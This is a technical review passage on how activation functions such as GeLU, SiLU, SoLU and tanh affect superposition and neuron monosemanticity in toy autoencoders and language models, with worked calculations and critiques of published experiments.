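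A bias near the minimum may also affect which features a neuron learns. With a bias of 0, the slope is about one half for any small input, so the correction to a weight hardly depends on the weight's size. With the bias at the minimum, the slope is about 0.43 times the weighted input, so a feature with twice the weight gets twice the correction from the same error. A feature whose weight starts slightly larger can therefore outgrow the others, as in the winner-take-all process that produces incidental polysemanticity. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that GeLU's curvature might help networks approximate complicated functions. Near the minimum, this curvature makes a neuron with small weights behave like one that squares its input.

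This would also explain the second part of the recipe. With large starting weights, neurons would be far from the minimum on most inputs, and their slopes there no longer depend on the weights in this way.

Finally, if a neuron's output is too high, training pushes its pre-activation towards GeLU's minimum from either side. This push weakens as the slope approaches zero.

### Why −1 and not −0.752?

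The explanation predicts that the best bias is −0.752, where GeLU has its minimum, but the sweep found a peak near −1. At −1, the response to the feature is 92 times as large as the response to interference of 0.2 and 49 times as large as the response to interference of −0.2. Both ratios are much higher than with a bias of 0 but lower than at the minimum.

Bias decay might account for the gap, because the relevant bias is the one a neuron has when it begins to settle on a feature. A bias that starts at −1 shrinks to −0.752 once the decay rate times the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 0.285. With a decay rate of 0.03, this takes about 3,200 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.003 and about 320 at 0.03. If learning speeds up in the same proportion, the best starting bias should be nearly the same at every learning rate, which fits the small shifts in the sweep. The calculation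 is rough because the loss gradient also changes GeLU biases from the first step.

A more negative bias may also help for a reason unrelated to decay, because it gives some protection against interference. Interference varies from input to input, and when it is strongly positive, it pushes a neuron up the steep side of the dip. Suppose the interference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the feature contributes 2. At a bias of about −0.98, the response to the feature is 24 times the root-mean-square response to interference, which is the highest ratio for any bias. At the minimum, the ratio is 20.

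The calculated best bias closely matches the observed peak, but it depends on the assumed weights and the strength of the feature. If the weights are half as large, the feature contributes 1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the best bias is about −0.77. With the larger weights and a feature at half strength, a bias of −0.75 does better than −1. The calculation also describes a neuron that has already settled on one feature, whereas the sweep varied the bias at the start of training.

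Alternatively, the bias of −1 may have more to do with the features than with GeLU. Features in these experiments have a maximum strength of 1, so if a neuron's weight for its feature is about 1, a bias of −1 is just enough to cancel that feature at full strength.

Two experiments would help decide between these explanations. One repeats the sweep with a different decay rate, and the other replaces GeLU with SiLU, whose minimum is at −1.278. The table shows the best starting bias each explanation predicts.

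| What determines the best start | GeLU, decay rate 0.03 | GeLU, decay rate 0.003 | SiLU, decay rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU's or SiLU's minimum, after decay | −1.0 (observed) | −0.77 | −1.7 |
| The spread of the interference | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| The maximum feature strength | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The first row assumes that neurons always settle on features after the same amount of training. Changing the decay rate distinguishes the first explanation from the other two, and using SiLU distinguishes the third from the first two.

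SiLU is almost exactly GeLU stretched by a factor of 1.7, so any explanation based on GeLU's shape predicts that the best bias will be stretched by the same factor, provided the weights grow to match. Finding that the best bias for SiLU is −1.7 would therefore show that the function's shape matters, but not that its minimum is the important part.

Changing the feature density would be another useful test. If the spread of the interference determines the best bias, rarer features should move that bias towards the minimum. For a contribution of 2 and the interference expected at a density of 1/256, the best bias is about −0.82. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the sweep with SiLU or with other decay rates.

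### Why a more negative start is worse

With ReLU, a starting bias that is too negative only delays training, because a neuron doesn't learn while its output is zero. In a GeLU network, the same starting bias puts the neuron to the left of GeLU's minimum, where it can already learn.

At a bias of −2, for example, GeLU's slope is −0.085, about the same as at −1. Because the slope is negative, training raises the neuron's output by pushing its pre-activation further down. The output starts at −0.046 and stays below zero as the pre-activation falls, so it has very little room to signal that a feature is present. Moving towards the minimum gives a stronger signal but still changes the output by only 0.12, whereas the output of a neuron on the rising side of the curve can increase without limit.

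Neurons that begin learning on the far side of the dip may therefore develop weights that are little use once their biases return to it. This would explain why GeLU has a peak where ReLU has a plateau. The explanation is only an inference from the shape of the curve, but recording each neuron's pre-activation during training could test it.

### The constant output of inactive neurons

A GeLU neuron that stays at its minimum outputs −0.17 on every input, whereas a silent ReLU neuron outputs zero. The next layer multiplies the −0.17 by the neuron's outgoing weights, which adds a constant to the network's output, as a bias would.

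The bias is too large to ignore. Suppose each of the decoder's 512 features has one neuron at the minimum with an outgoing weight of 0.7. A feature at full strength that adds 2 to its neuron's pre-activation raises the matching output by 0.90, which is close to the right size. But the resting output of −0.17 lowers every output by 0.12, whether or not the feature is present. With about 504 features absent, the squared errors add up to about 7, compared with an expected loss of 2.67 for a network that always outputs zero.

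The decoder has no output bias to correct this, but a spare neuron can act as one. A neuron with no incoming weights and a bias at GeLU's minimum always outputs −0.17, and outgoing weights of −0.7 turn that into +0.12 on each of the 512 outputs. This is easier than in a ReLU network, where a neuron needs a positive bias to supply a nonzero constant.

A constant output can also affect training. In *Rethinking Activation Functions*, Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026) trained pairs of networks to imitate a third one. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one had a constant subtracted from its activation function (0.115 for GeLU) so that the function's average output was close to zero at the start. The adjusted network learned more slowly at first but ended with a lower loss.

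Peng and colleagues also prove that, for a squared-error loss, a nonzero average output makes the loss curve more sharply in the direction where all the outgoing weights change together. The increase depends on the square of the average, so a negative average has the same effect as a positive one of the same size. For 1,024 GeLU neurons that all output −0.159, their formula gives an extra curvature of about 2 × 1,024 × 0.159² ≈ 52 for the decoder's loss, while ReLU neurons that output zero add none.

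Training with large steps cannot settle where the curvature is too high, so the constant could be one reason why the GeLU peak shifts with the learning rate. Peng and colleagues' results don't show whether the effect helps or harms monosemanticity, because they did not measure it and their networks had several layers.

### What the score misses

Jermyn and colleagues leave negative outputs out of the sum in the monosemanticity score because inactive GeLU neurons produce them all the time. This removes this constant negative output from the score, but it also excludes real responses that stay within GeLU's negative range.

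For example, a GeLU neuron with a bias of −1 has a resting output of −0.159. One feature adds 2 to its pre-activation, which raises the output to 0.841. Five other features each add 0.9, and each on its own raises the output to −0.046. These five outputs are still negative, so the neuron gets a perfect score of 1. If we instead measure how far each feature moves the output from its resting value, the responses are 1 for the main feature and 0.113 for each of the others, and the score falls to 0.64. The next layer can use these changes because it can easily subtract a constant.

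The score can also miss a neuron that responds to only one feature. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −2 and its one feature moves its input to GeLU's minimum. Its output is −0.170 when that feature is present and −0.046 for every other feature. There are no positive outputs to add up, so the score is −0.046 divided by the tiny constant δ. The result is a huge negative number, and the neuron counts as not monosemantic.

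Both errors could sharpen the peak in the sweep. A moderately negative bias hides weak responses to other features, which raises the score, and a very negative bias can hide even the main response, which lowers the score. The first error can't fully explain the rise, because ReLU networks also become more monosemantic when their biases start out negative, and their hidden responses really are zero. But the height and width of the GeLU peak may be partly due to the scoring method.

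Measuring every response from the resting output would remove the blind spot, but it would require a different cut-off. If a GeLU neuron at its minimum has a weight vector of length 2 pointing exactly along one feature's direction, that feature changes its output by 1.29. The other 511 features each change it by only about 0.013 on average, but these changes add up to 6.9. The corrected score would be about 0.16, far below the 0.999 needed to count as monosemantic. Squaring the responses before adding them makes small ones count less and raises the score to about 0.84. One feature can therefore dominate a GeLU neuron, but the neuron can't suppress its responses to the others as completely as a ReLU neuron can.

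### A comparison with a different score

In their experiments on clustered data, Abedsoltan and colleagues scored each aligned neuron by the share of its squared output that came from its own cluster, so negative outputs count too. Their comparison of ReLU and GeLU gave mixed results:

| 25 clusters, 4,096 neurons | ReLU | GeLU |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 3,879 | 431 |
| Active neurons aligned with one cluster | 16% | 78% |
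| Average score of the aligned neurons | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Aligned neurons with a score above one half | 66% | 46% |

GeLU networks relied on far fewer neurons than ReLU networks, and most of these had weights aligned with a single cluster. But the aligned neurons' activity was less concentrated on that cluster. In two further experiments with 50 clusters, this concentration averaged 0.97 and 0.98 for ReLU neurons, and 0.66 and 0.72 for GeLU neurons.

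Part of this difference may come from the constant output. If a GeLU neuron rests at its minimum for the other 24 clusters, its squared output is 0.029 for each, or 0.69 in total. If its average squared output in its own cluster is 0.55, the neuron would score 0.44 even though it responds to no other cluster. Subtracting each neuron's resting output before squaring would show how much of the difference remains without this effect.

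All the biases in these networks started at zero, so the comparison doesn't test the recipe of starting them at −1. It does show that the choice of score can decide which activation function looks more monosemantic, since counting aligned weights favours GeLU and counting squared outputs favours ReLU.

### Negative outputs in language models

Ignoring negative outputs matters more because some trained language models use them. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied three models that use SiLU: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, they picked the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution and set those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero.

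This small change made all three models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To raise the models' overall prediction error by the same amount, the researchers had to make the same change to between 20% and 50% of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, and that damaged grammar much less. The result shows that the models depend on what the first group of neurons does below zero, but it doesn't show whether each of those neurons represents one feature or several.

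*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes one such neuron. It detects a direction related to the word "again" and normally weakens it. When that direction is only weakly present, however, SiLU's value is negative, which makes the neuron strengthen the direction instead. A score that counted only positive outputs would miss this strengthening.

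## Comparing many activation functions in small autoencoders

ReLU and GeLU are only two of many activation functions. Two studies compared a wider range by swapping the function in the compression model of Elhage and colleagues. This model is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it squeezes a list of features x into a few hidden values h:

h = Wx

x′ = f(Wᵀh + b)

The autoencoders apply the activation function f to the recovered features x′, not to the hidden values. These experiments can therefore show how well each function recovers features that share dimensions, but not whether it leads hidden neurons to learn single features.

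### Six functions

Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared ReLU, GeLU, SiLU, SoLU, the sigmoid and tanh. Tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. One set of models compressed ten features into five dimensions, with each feature less important than the one before. Another set compressed two features into one dimension.

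| Function | Ten features in five dimensions | Two features in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Most important features when dense, opposite pairs when sparse | Stores both at densities below about 0.1 |
| GeLU and SiLU | Usually at most two features per dimension, one of them dominant | Often stores only one, even when features are very sparse |
| Sigmoid | Sharing in every dimension as soon as features are at all sparse | Much like ReLU |
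| Tanh | Most important features at every density | Almost like a linear model |
| SoLU | Some sharing at every density | Mostly stores both, but favours the more important one when dense |

In a third experiment, the models compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions. Tanh models stored one feature per dimension. ReLU models tended to settle at exactly one or two features per dimension as the density changed, which no other function did. For the sigmoid and SoLU, Lad and Kostolansky report nearly 20 features per dimension, but 200 features in 20 dimensions can't exceed ten per dimension.

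The measure probably reflects the size of the weights. Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions, which works when each stored feature has a length of about 1. The sigmoid and SoLU need larger weights. The sigmoid's pre-activation has to rise by 9.2 to move its output from 0.01 to 0.99, and with 200 outputs, SoLU returns 1 for a feature present alone only when its pre-activation is about 4.15. If Lad and Kostolansky used the same measure, an average squared length of 2 would give a count of 400 for 200 features.

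They suggest that GeLU and SiLU may be more interpretable choices for larger models, because the small autoencoders that used them shared less at high sparsity. However, a calculation from GeLU's formula suggests that sharing should still have the lower loss. Suppose a model has one dimension for two very sparse, equally important features, and its biases are zero. If the features point in opposite directions with a squared length of about 1.2, each appearance of a feature causes an average squared error of about 0.022, nearly all of it from a small negative output for the absent feature. If the model drops one feature, each appearance of that feature causes an average squared error of 1/3. Sharing therefore has about an eighth of the total error, and its error remains lower unless one feature is roughly 16 times as important as the other.

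The GeLU models that kept only one feature had probably not reached the lowest loss, possibly because of their starting weights or too little training. Lad and Kostolansky don't report how many random starts they used, whereas Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for each point in their ReLU version of this experiment and discarded the worst.

### Twenty-six more

A later forum post, *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, repeated the exercise with 26 functions besides ReLU, including the five that Lad and Kostolansky had tested. Its author describes it as a small exploration made without prior predictions and considers the results low-stakes and likely correct, but calls the main observations confusing.

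The author concludes that smooth, asymmetric functions with no negative outputs encourage superposition, but this rule fits the results poorly. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that always stays above zero, does fit, as it put every feature in superposition, however unimportant. Tanh and SELU, which both go well below zero, also fit, as they led to very little superposition. But the post lists leaky ReLU and GeLU alongside softplus as the functions with the most superposition, and both have negative outputs. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does, isn't smooth either.

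Losses ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the author found little difference between functions. More superposition lowered the loss by a factor of ten at most. This is only weak evidence that superposition hardly matters for performance, because the experiments included densities as low as 0.001, where a model that always outputs zero has an average squared error of about 0.0003 per feature, within the range of losses above.

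The same author's follow-up, *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition 1*, used different code and reached losses of 0.001 to 0.01. It concludes that *sharp*, asymmetric functions without negative outputs encourage superposition, where the first post had said smooth ones. The individual results conflict too:

| Function | Lad and Kostolansky | Survey | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
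| GeLU | Less sharing than ReLU when sparse | Less than ReLU when sparse, but among the functions with the most | Slightly less than ReLU, but among the functions with the most |
| Sigmoid | Widespread sharing | Enormous sharing among unimportant features | Limited, apart from opposite pairs |
| Tanh | Almost none | Very limited | Limited, apart from opposite pairs |
| SoLU | Sharing at every density | More than ReLU at first, less as features become sparser | Among the functions with the most |

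The two statements about GeLU are compatible if the list of functions with the most superposition leaves out ReLU, the baseline. GeLU models could then have less superposition than ReLU models but more than models with nearly any other function. Neither post states this or gives numbers for the amount of superposition. The comparison also depends on feature density, since the survey found more superposition in GeLU models than in ReLU models when features were dense. Its author suggests that GeLU's dip below zero lets a model fit in a few unimportant features.

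In *Experiments in Superposition*, a report from a weekend research event, Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023) found more superposition with GeLU than with ReLU in models that had both common and rare features. It is therefore uncertain, even in toy autoencoders, whether GeLU increases or reduces superposition relative to ReLU.

The sigmoid result may be wrong. The survey's author suspects a bug or a floating-point error, and the follow-up found much less sharing. Different code might explain the change, but Lad and Kostolansky also used an autoencoder with the sigmoid at the end, and their result is closer to the first post's.

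### When the function cannot produce the targets

In all these experiments the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1, and most are exactly 0. Some activation functions can't produce such outputs. Lad and Kostolansky use this to explain why the sigmoid and tanh gave opposite results, because the sigmoid's range matches that of the correct outputs, while half of tanh's range is negative, which is useless here.

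The contrast depends entirely on the choice of targets, because tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid:

tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1

If we rescale the features so that −1 means absent and 1 means fully present, a tanh autoencoder can copy any sigmoid autoencoder trained on the original features. It needs weights half as large and adjusted biases, and its squared error is exactly four times as large because the rescaling doubles the difference between each target and output. The best tanh model would therefore have the same arrangement of features as the best sigmoid model. So we can't conclude anything about S-shaped curves in general from the finding that one function produces superposition and the other doesn't.

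Several functions in the survey do worse. Log-sigmoid and log-softmax have only negative outputs, so they can't represent any feature that is present. Softmin turns a higher pre-activation into a lower output. In this model a feature can only raise its own pre-activation, by its strength times the squared length of its direction, so softmin lowers the output when it should rise. In the survey, log-softmax failed to converge and softmin reversed the order of importance.

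Large overlaps between feature directions aren't always superposition. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that also requires a decoder to be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy. A log-sigmoid model can have enormous overlaps even though its own output function recovers none of the features. These comparisons mostly rely on pictures of WᵀW, the table of overlaps, which show whether the directions overlap but not whether a decoder can recover the features.

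### Flat where a feature is absent

The survey's other explanation is that negative outputs stop a function from hiding interference. We can check this with two features that point in opposite directions. When one is present at full strength, the other has a pre-activation of −1, but its output should be 0.

| Function | Output at −1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
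| GeLU | −0.159 | 0.025 |
| SiLU | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| ELU and CELU | −0.632 | 0.400 |
| Tanh | −0.762 | 0.580 |
| Linear | −1 | 1 |
| SELU | −1.111 | 1.235 |

This order matches much of the survey, which found a lot of superposition with leaky ReLU and GeLU, less with ELU and CELU, and little with tanh and SELU. The match is only rough, because training can also change the weights and biases.

Symmetry seems to be less important. In the model of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, superposition lowers the loss with t³, even though t³ is symmetric and passes negative values. Their features were also symmetric around zero. But t³ is very flat near zero. Tanhshrink (x − tanh(x)) is also symmetric and behaves like x³/3 near zero. In the follow-up, autoencoders with tanhshrink also showed significant superposition.

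A function may therefore encourage sharing when it is nearly flat at the output that means "absent". ReLU is flat at 0 for every negative input, and the sigmoid flattens near 0 when its input is very negative. Tanh is flat only near −1 and 1 and is steepest at 0. This is an inference from the formulas, but it would explain why tanh and the sigmoid swap roles when the targets change.

A cleaner test changes the flatness without changing the range. *Controlling Superposition* tested leaky ReLUs whose slope for negative inputs varied from 0 (an ordinary ReLU) to 1 (a linear function). All of them pass positive inputs through unchanged, so every model could produce the targets. With five features in two dimensions, the ReLU model stored all five in superposition and the linear model stored two, and the change between them was gradual.

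A short calculation shows why the change should be gradual. Suppose two very sparse, equally important features share a dimension in opposite directions of squared length L, and the slope is a. A feature of strength 1 causes an error of (1 − L)² in its own output and a²L² in the other. The best L is 1/(1 + a²), which gives a total of a²/(1 + a²). Compared with dropping one feature, the error of sharing is

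2a²/(1 + a²)

times as large. This is 0 for a ReLU, 0.4 for a slope of 0.5 and 1 for a linear function, where sharing no longer helps.

### Turning the hidden axes

Lad and Kostolansky also plotted which features each hidden dimension responds to, and described some dimensions as monosemantic or polysemantic neurons. But rotating the hidden layer changes these plots without changing the model's output.

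Take two models that each represent four features in two dimensions, arranged as two opposite pairs. The pairs lie along the axes in one model and are rotated by 45 degrees in the other. All the biases are zero.

| | Pairs on the axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) |
| Features per axis | 2 | 4 |
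| Hidden values when only the first feature is present, at 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Pre-activations at the output | (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0) |

Since f receives the same numbers in both models, they have the same loss whether f is ReLU, GeLU or any other output function. The function can't favour two features per axis over four, so Lad and Kostolansky's finding that GeLU models put at most two features on a neuron can't be a direct effect of GeLU. If the finding is more than chance, something else must have singled out the axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) lists optimisers and the choice of starting weights among the possible causes.

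The same problem affects a result from Thaman and colleagues. They trained this kind of autoencoder on 32 features with between 20 and 120 hidden dimensions, and found polysemanticity even with far more dimensions than features. A random rotation would produce that result even if all 32 feature directions were at right angles. They also tried dropout, which randomly sets hidden values to zero during training. Dropout acts on individual dimensions, so it makes the axes special. Moderate dropout seemed to move features away from the axes, and rates above 50% to move them back.

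In the experiment with one hidden dimension, the single axis can be flipped but not rotated, so the hidden value really does respond to either one feature or two. But the experiment has more features than dimensions, so it can't show which kind of neuron a network learns when it has enough neurons for every feature.

The comparisons are evidence that the output function affects how many features a network can usefully store in a given number of dimensions, but not that any of these functions makes hidden neurons monosemantic.

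### Moving the function to the hidden layer

*200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems, separates two kinds of superposition along these lines. Bottleneck superposition compresses existing features through a linear layer so that the network can recover them later. Neuron superposition occurs immediately after an activation function, when a layer has computed more features than it has neurons. The list includes the question of whether GeLU acts like a smoother ReLU in either case, and the survey addressed only bottleneck superposition. The sweep of GeLU's starting bias used GeLU on the hidden neurons, so its results don't conflict with any of the autoencoder results.

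The effect of SoLU can depend heavily on where in the network it is applied. As an output function, it makes features compete even though they occur independently, which Lad and Kostolansky consider a poor fit for the task. Elhage and colleagues applied it to the hidden neurons of transformers and found that it increased the share of neurons they could readily interpret.

Thaman and colleagues also trained networks to compute functions such as x² and the larger of |x| and |y|, using ReLU or GeLU. The GeLU networks learned more extreme weights for x² and did better on the second task. They don't report how many neurons responded to a single feature.

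Bird tested the hidden layer with a control that the other comparisons lack. One autoencoder applied tanh to each hidden value separately, and the other applied it to the length of the whole hidden vector and kept the vector's direction. Both functions turn (1.41, 0) into (0.89, 0), but the first turns the diagonal vector (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76) and the second turns it into (0.63, 0.63). Only the first function therefore treats the axes differently from other directions.

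The hidden vectors tended to cluster around particular directions with the ordinary tanh, but stayed more evenly spread with the rotation-symmetric version. Bird repeated the comparison with functions based on leaky ReLU, and found preliminary signs that clustering is associated with a higher reconstruction error. These results are good evidence that a hidden activation function can organise representations around the axes, though a cluster near an axis could still contain more than one feature.

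Comparisons of single neurons also need several random initializations. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained pairs of toy models that differed only in their initial weights, with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both models had stored, almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other model. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either of the large comparisons with several initializations per activation function.

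## Language models trained with a different activation function

Results from toy networks may not carry over to networks trained on text. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues trained language models with SoLU instead of GeLU in their MLP layers. The models had 1 to 64 layers and up to about 50 billion parameters. At most sizes, many more neurons looked interpretable with SoLU than with GeLU. But the SoLU models also had an extra normalisation step, so the difference may not come from the activation function alone.

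### Concentrated and spread-out inputs

SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight. For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponential of each 4 is about 54.6 and that of each 1 is about 2.7, and the four exponentials add up to about 114.6. Each 4 therefore gets a weight of 54.6/114.6 = 0.476, and each 1 gets a weight of 0.024.

| Pre-activations | Softmax weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
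| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large values are 4 times as large as the small ones before SoLU and 80 times as large after it. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU shortens the first to 3.79 and the second to 1. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it is represented by one neuron than if it is spread across several, which is the incentive Elhage and colleagues wanted to create.

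Strongly activated neurons also reduce each other's output. A neuron with a pre-activation of 4 outputs 3.79 when the other neurons are at zero, but only 1.91 when a second neuron is also at 4.

### The added LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues eliminated this loss by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average from every value, divides the results by the layer's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron.

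With the LayerNorm, every SoLU model performed like a GeLU model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent difference on other tasks. Elhage and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so these results may slightly underestimate its performance.

The LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's denominator. Call this denominator S. The output of neuron i is then xᵢ·e^(xᵢ)/S, with the same S for every neuron in the layer. If m and s are the average and standard deviation of the values xᵢ·e^(xᵢ), those of the SoLU outputs are m/S and s/S. Before its learned scale and shift, LayerNorm therefore gives

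(xᵢ·e^(xᵢ)/S − m/S) / (s/S) = (xᵢ·e^(xᵢ) − m) / s

LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator S, apart from a negligible effect of the tiny constant it uses to avoid dividing by zero. Applying x·eˣ to each neuron separately, followed by LayerNorm, would therefore give the same network. Like GeLU, x·eˣ dips below zero for negative inputs, with a minimum of −0.37 at x = −1, but it grows much faster for positive inputs. The softmax affects only the values before LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues chose to interpret.

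Neurons still compete after the denominator cancels, because one very large value increases the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides every value by. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One feature raises the first neuron's pre-activation to 4, another raises the last four to 1 each, and the rest are zero. The table gives each output relative to that of a neuron with a pre-activation of zero, leaving out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

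| Features present | First neuron after SoLU | Last four neurons after SoLU | First neuron after LayerNorm | Last four neurons after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | 3.55 | 0 | 3.02 | 0 |
| Spread-out feature | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Both | 3.19 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.04 |

SoLU weakens a feature spread across several neurons, even when that feature occurs alone. LayerNorm then makes it strong again, unless a feature represented by a single neuron is also present. A network could therefore keep many features in superposition and use them whenever no single neuron dominates.

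Elhage and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the recovered performance. They regard the loss and recovery as circumstantial evidence that language models rely on superposition. But they originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those benefits could also explain some of the recovery.

### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues randomly chose 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from a GeLU model at each of five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Some of the researchers then judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 passages that made it fire strongly, with darker shading for stronger activations. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The rule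 could be a particular word or something broader, such as any phrase about music.

| Model | GeLU neurons marked interpretable | SoLU neurons marked interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is unlikely to be due to chance. If the neurons are independent samples, the difference between two groups of 60 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Combining the four smaller sizes reduces this to about 4.5 points, far less than the gain of 25. At 64 layers, the gain of 9 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

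Elhage and colleagues don't know why SoLU helped less in the largest model. Its neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, so they could still be monosemantic even if a judge didn't recognise those concepts in two minutes. Alternatively, SoLU may have less effect in very deep models.

In a 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, the share of neurons that looked interpretable was about halfway between the shares in the GeLU and SoLU models. The extra LayerNorm may therefore account for about half of the gain. This estimate is based on only 60 neurons from one model, so the true contribution could be anything from almost none of the gain to nearly all of it.

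### What LayerNorm lets through

Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Upper-tier features are each represented by a single neuron and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is present.

If this is right, a neuron that looks interpretable before the LayerNorm should look less so after it. When no neuron dominates, LayerNorm scales up all the small activations, including those from features spread across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues looked at text from the whole range of each neuron's activations, not just the strongest. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, they found many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm, especially among weak activations.

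One of the researchers examined a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the description after the LayerNorm. He did the sorting informally and knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, so his expectations may have influenced the result. The researchers thought the difference was too striking to be explained by bias alone, but the result relies on one person's judgments about one neuron.

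Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, found no convincing evidence of hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model. They took the lowest 10% of activations before the LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it, and measured the change in loss. None of these neurons stood out as much more important than its activation suggested. They also looked for places in the text where the MLP layer mattered even though no single neuron was strongly active. LayerNorm did not scale up the activations there any more than at random places.

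These negative results are weak evidence too. The team did the work quickly at a research event, warned that it might contain errors and considered the question unresolved. If they removed neurons one at a time, as their plots suggest, they could easily have missed a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, because each neuron would carry only a small part of it.

Elhage and colleagues point out that hidden features might mislead someone who looked only at the SoLU activations into thinking they had understood every feature. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* asks whether the features that get their own neurons are the most common or important ones, which would make the method more reassuring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that constraints on individual layers may not remove a network's incentive to use superposition, and therefore suggests trying constraints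 on the whole network, such as sparse weights.

### Judging neurons by their strongest activations

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that such a neuron would usually be monosemantic at weaker activations as well, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to make the strong activations cleaner. They now consider the measure a poor guide for choosing architectures meant to be monosemantic. In later work on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues examined the full range of activations instead.

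Research on vision models supports the caveat. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its effect on the network. Weaker activations often came from very different inputs, which one could not reliably predict from the highest activations.

The test also had no negative examples, except those that happened to appear in the same passages. For example, if a neuron responded to only some phrases about music, a judge who saw only those phrases could mistake it for a general music neuron.

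SoLU could make neurons look more specialized without changing which features they respond to. Suppose one feature gives a neuron a pre-activation of 4 and an unrelated one gives it a pre-activation of 2. GeLU's outputs are 4.00 and 1.95, so both features are easy to see. With SoLU, the first output is about 15 times the second if the softmax's denominator is the same in both cases. Because the shading showed the size of each activation, the judges could have overlooked the second feature.

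The differences between judges fit this explanation. All three judges marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, but one marked only about 20% of GeLU neurons, while the other two marked about 40%. Elhage and colleagues thought the first judge had stricter standards and was less willing to ignore small activations. Such a judge would mark down GeLU neurons more than SoLU neurons if small activations were easier to see in GeLU neurons. One could check how much this matters by applying the same stretching to the GeLU neurons before showing them to judges.

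There is better evidence for some SoLU neurons. In a one-layer model, each neuron directly affects the prediction of the next token (a word or word fragment), if we ignore complications from LayerNorm, so researchers can read this effect from the weights. One neuron's strong activations came from text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of ordinary English words, as one would expect from a base64 neuron. Elhage and colleagues also say that they had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layers of ordinary models, but easily understood many neurons in the early layers of SoLU models.

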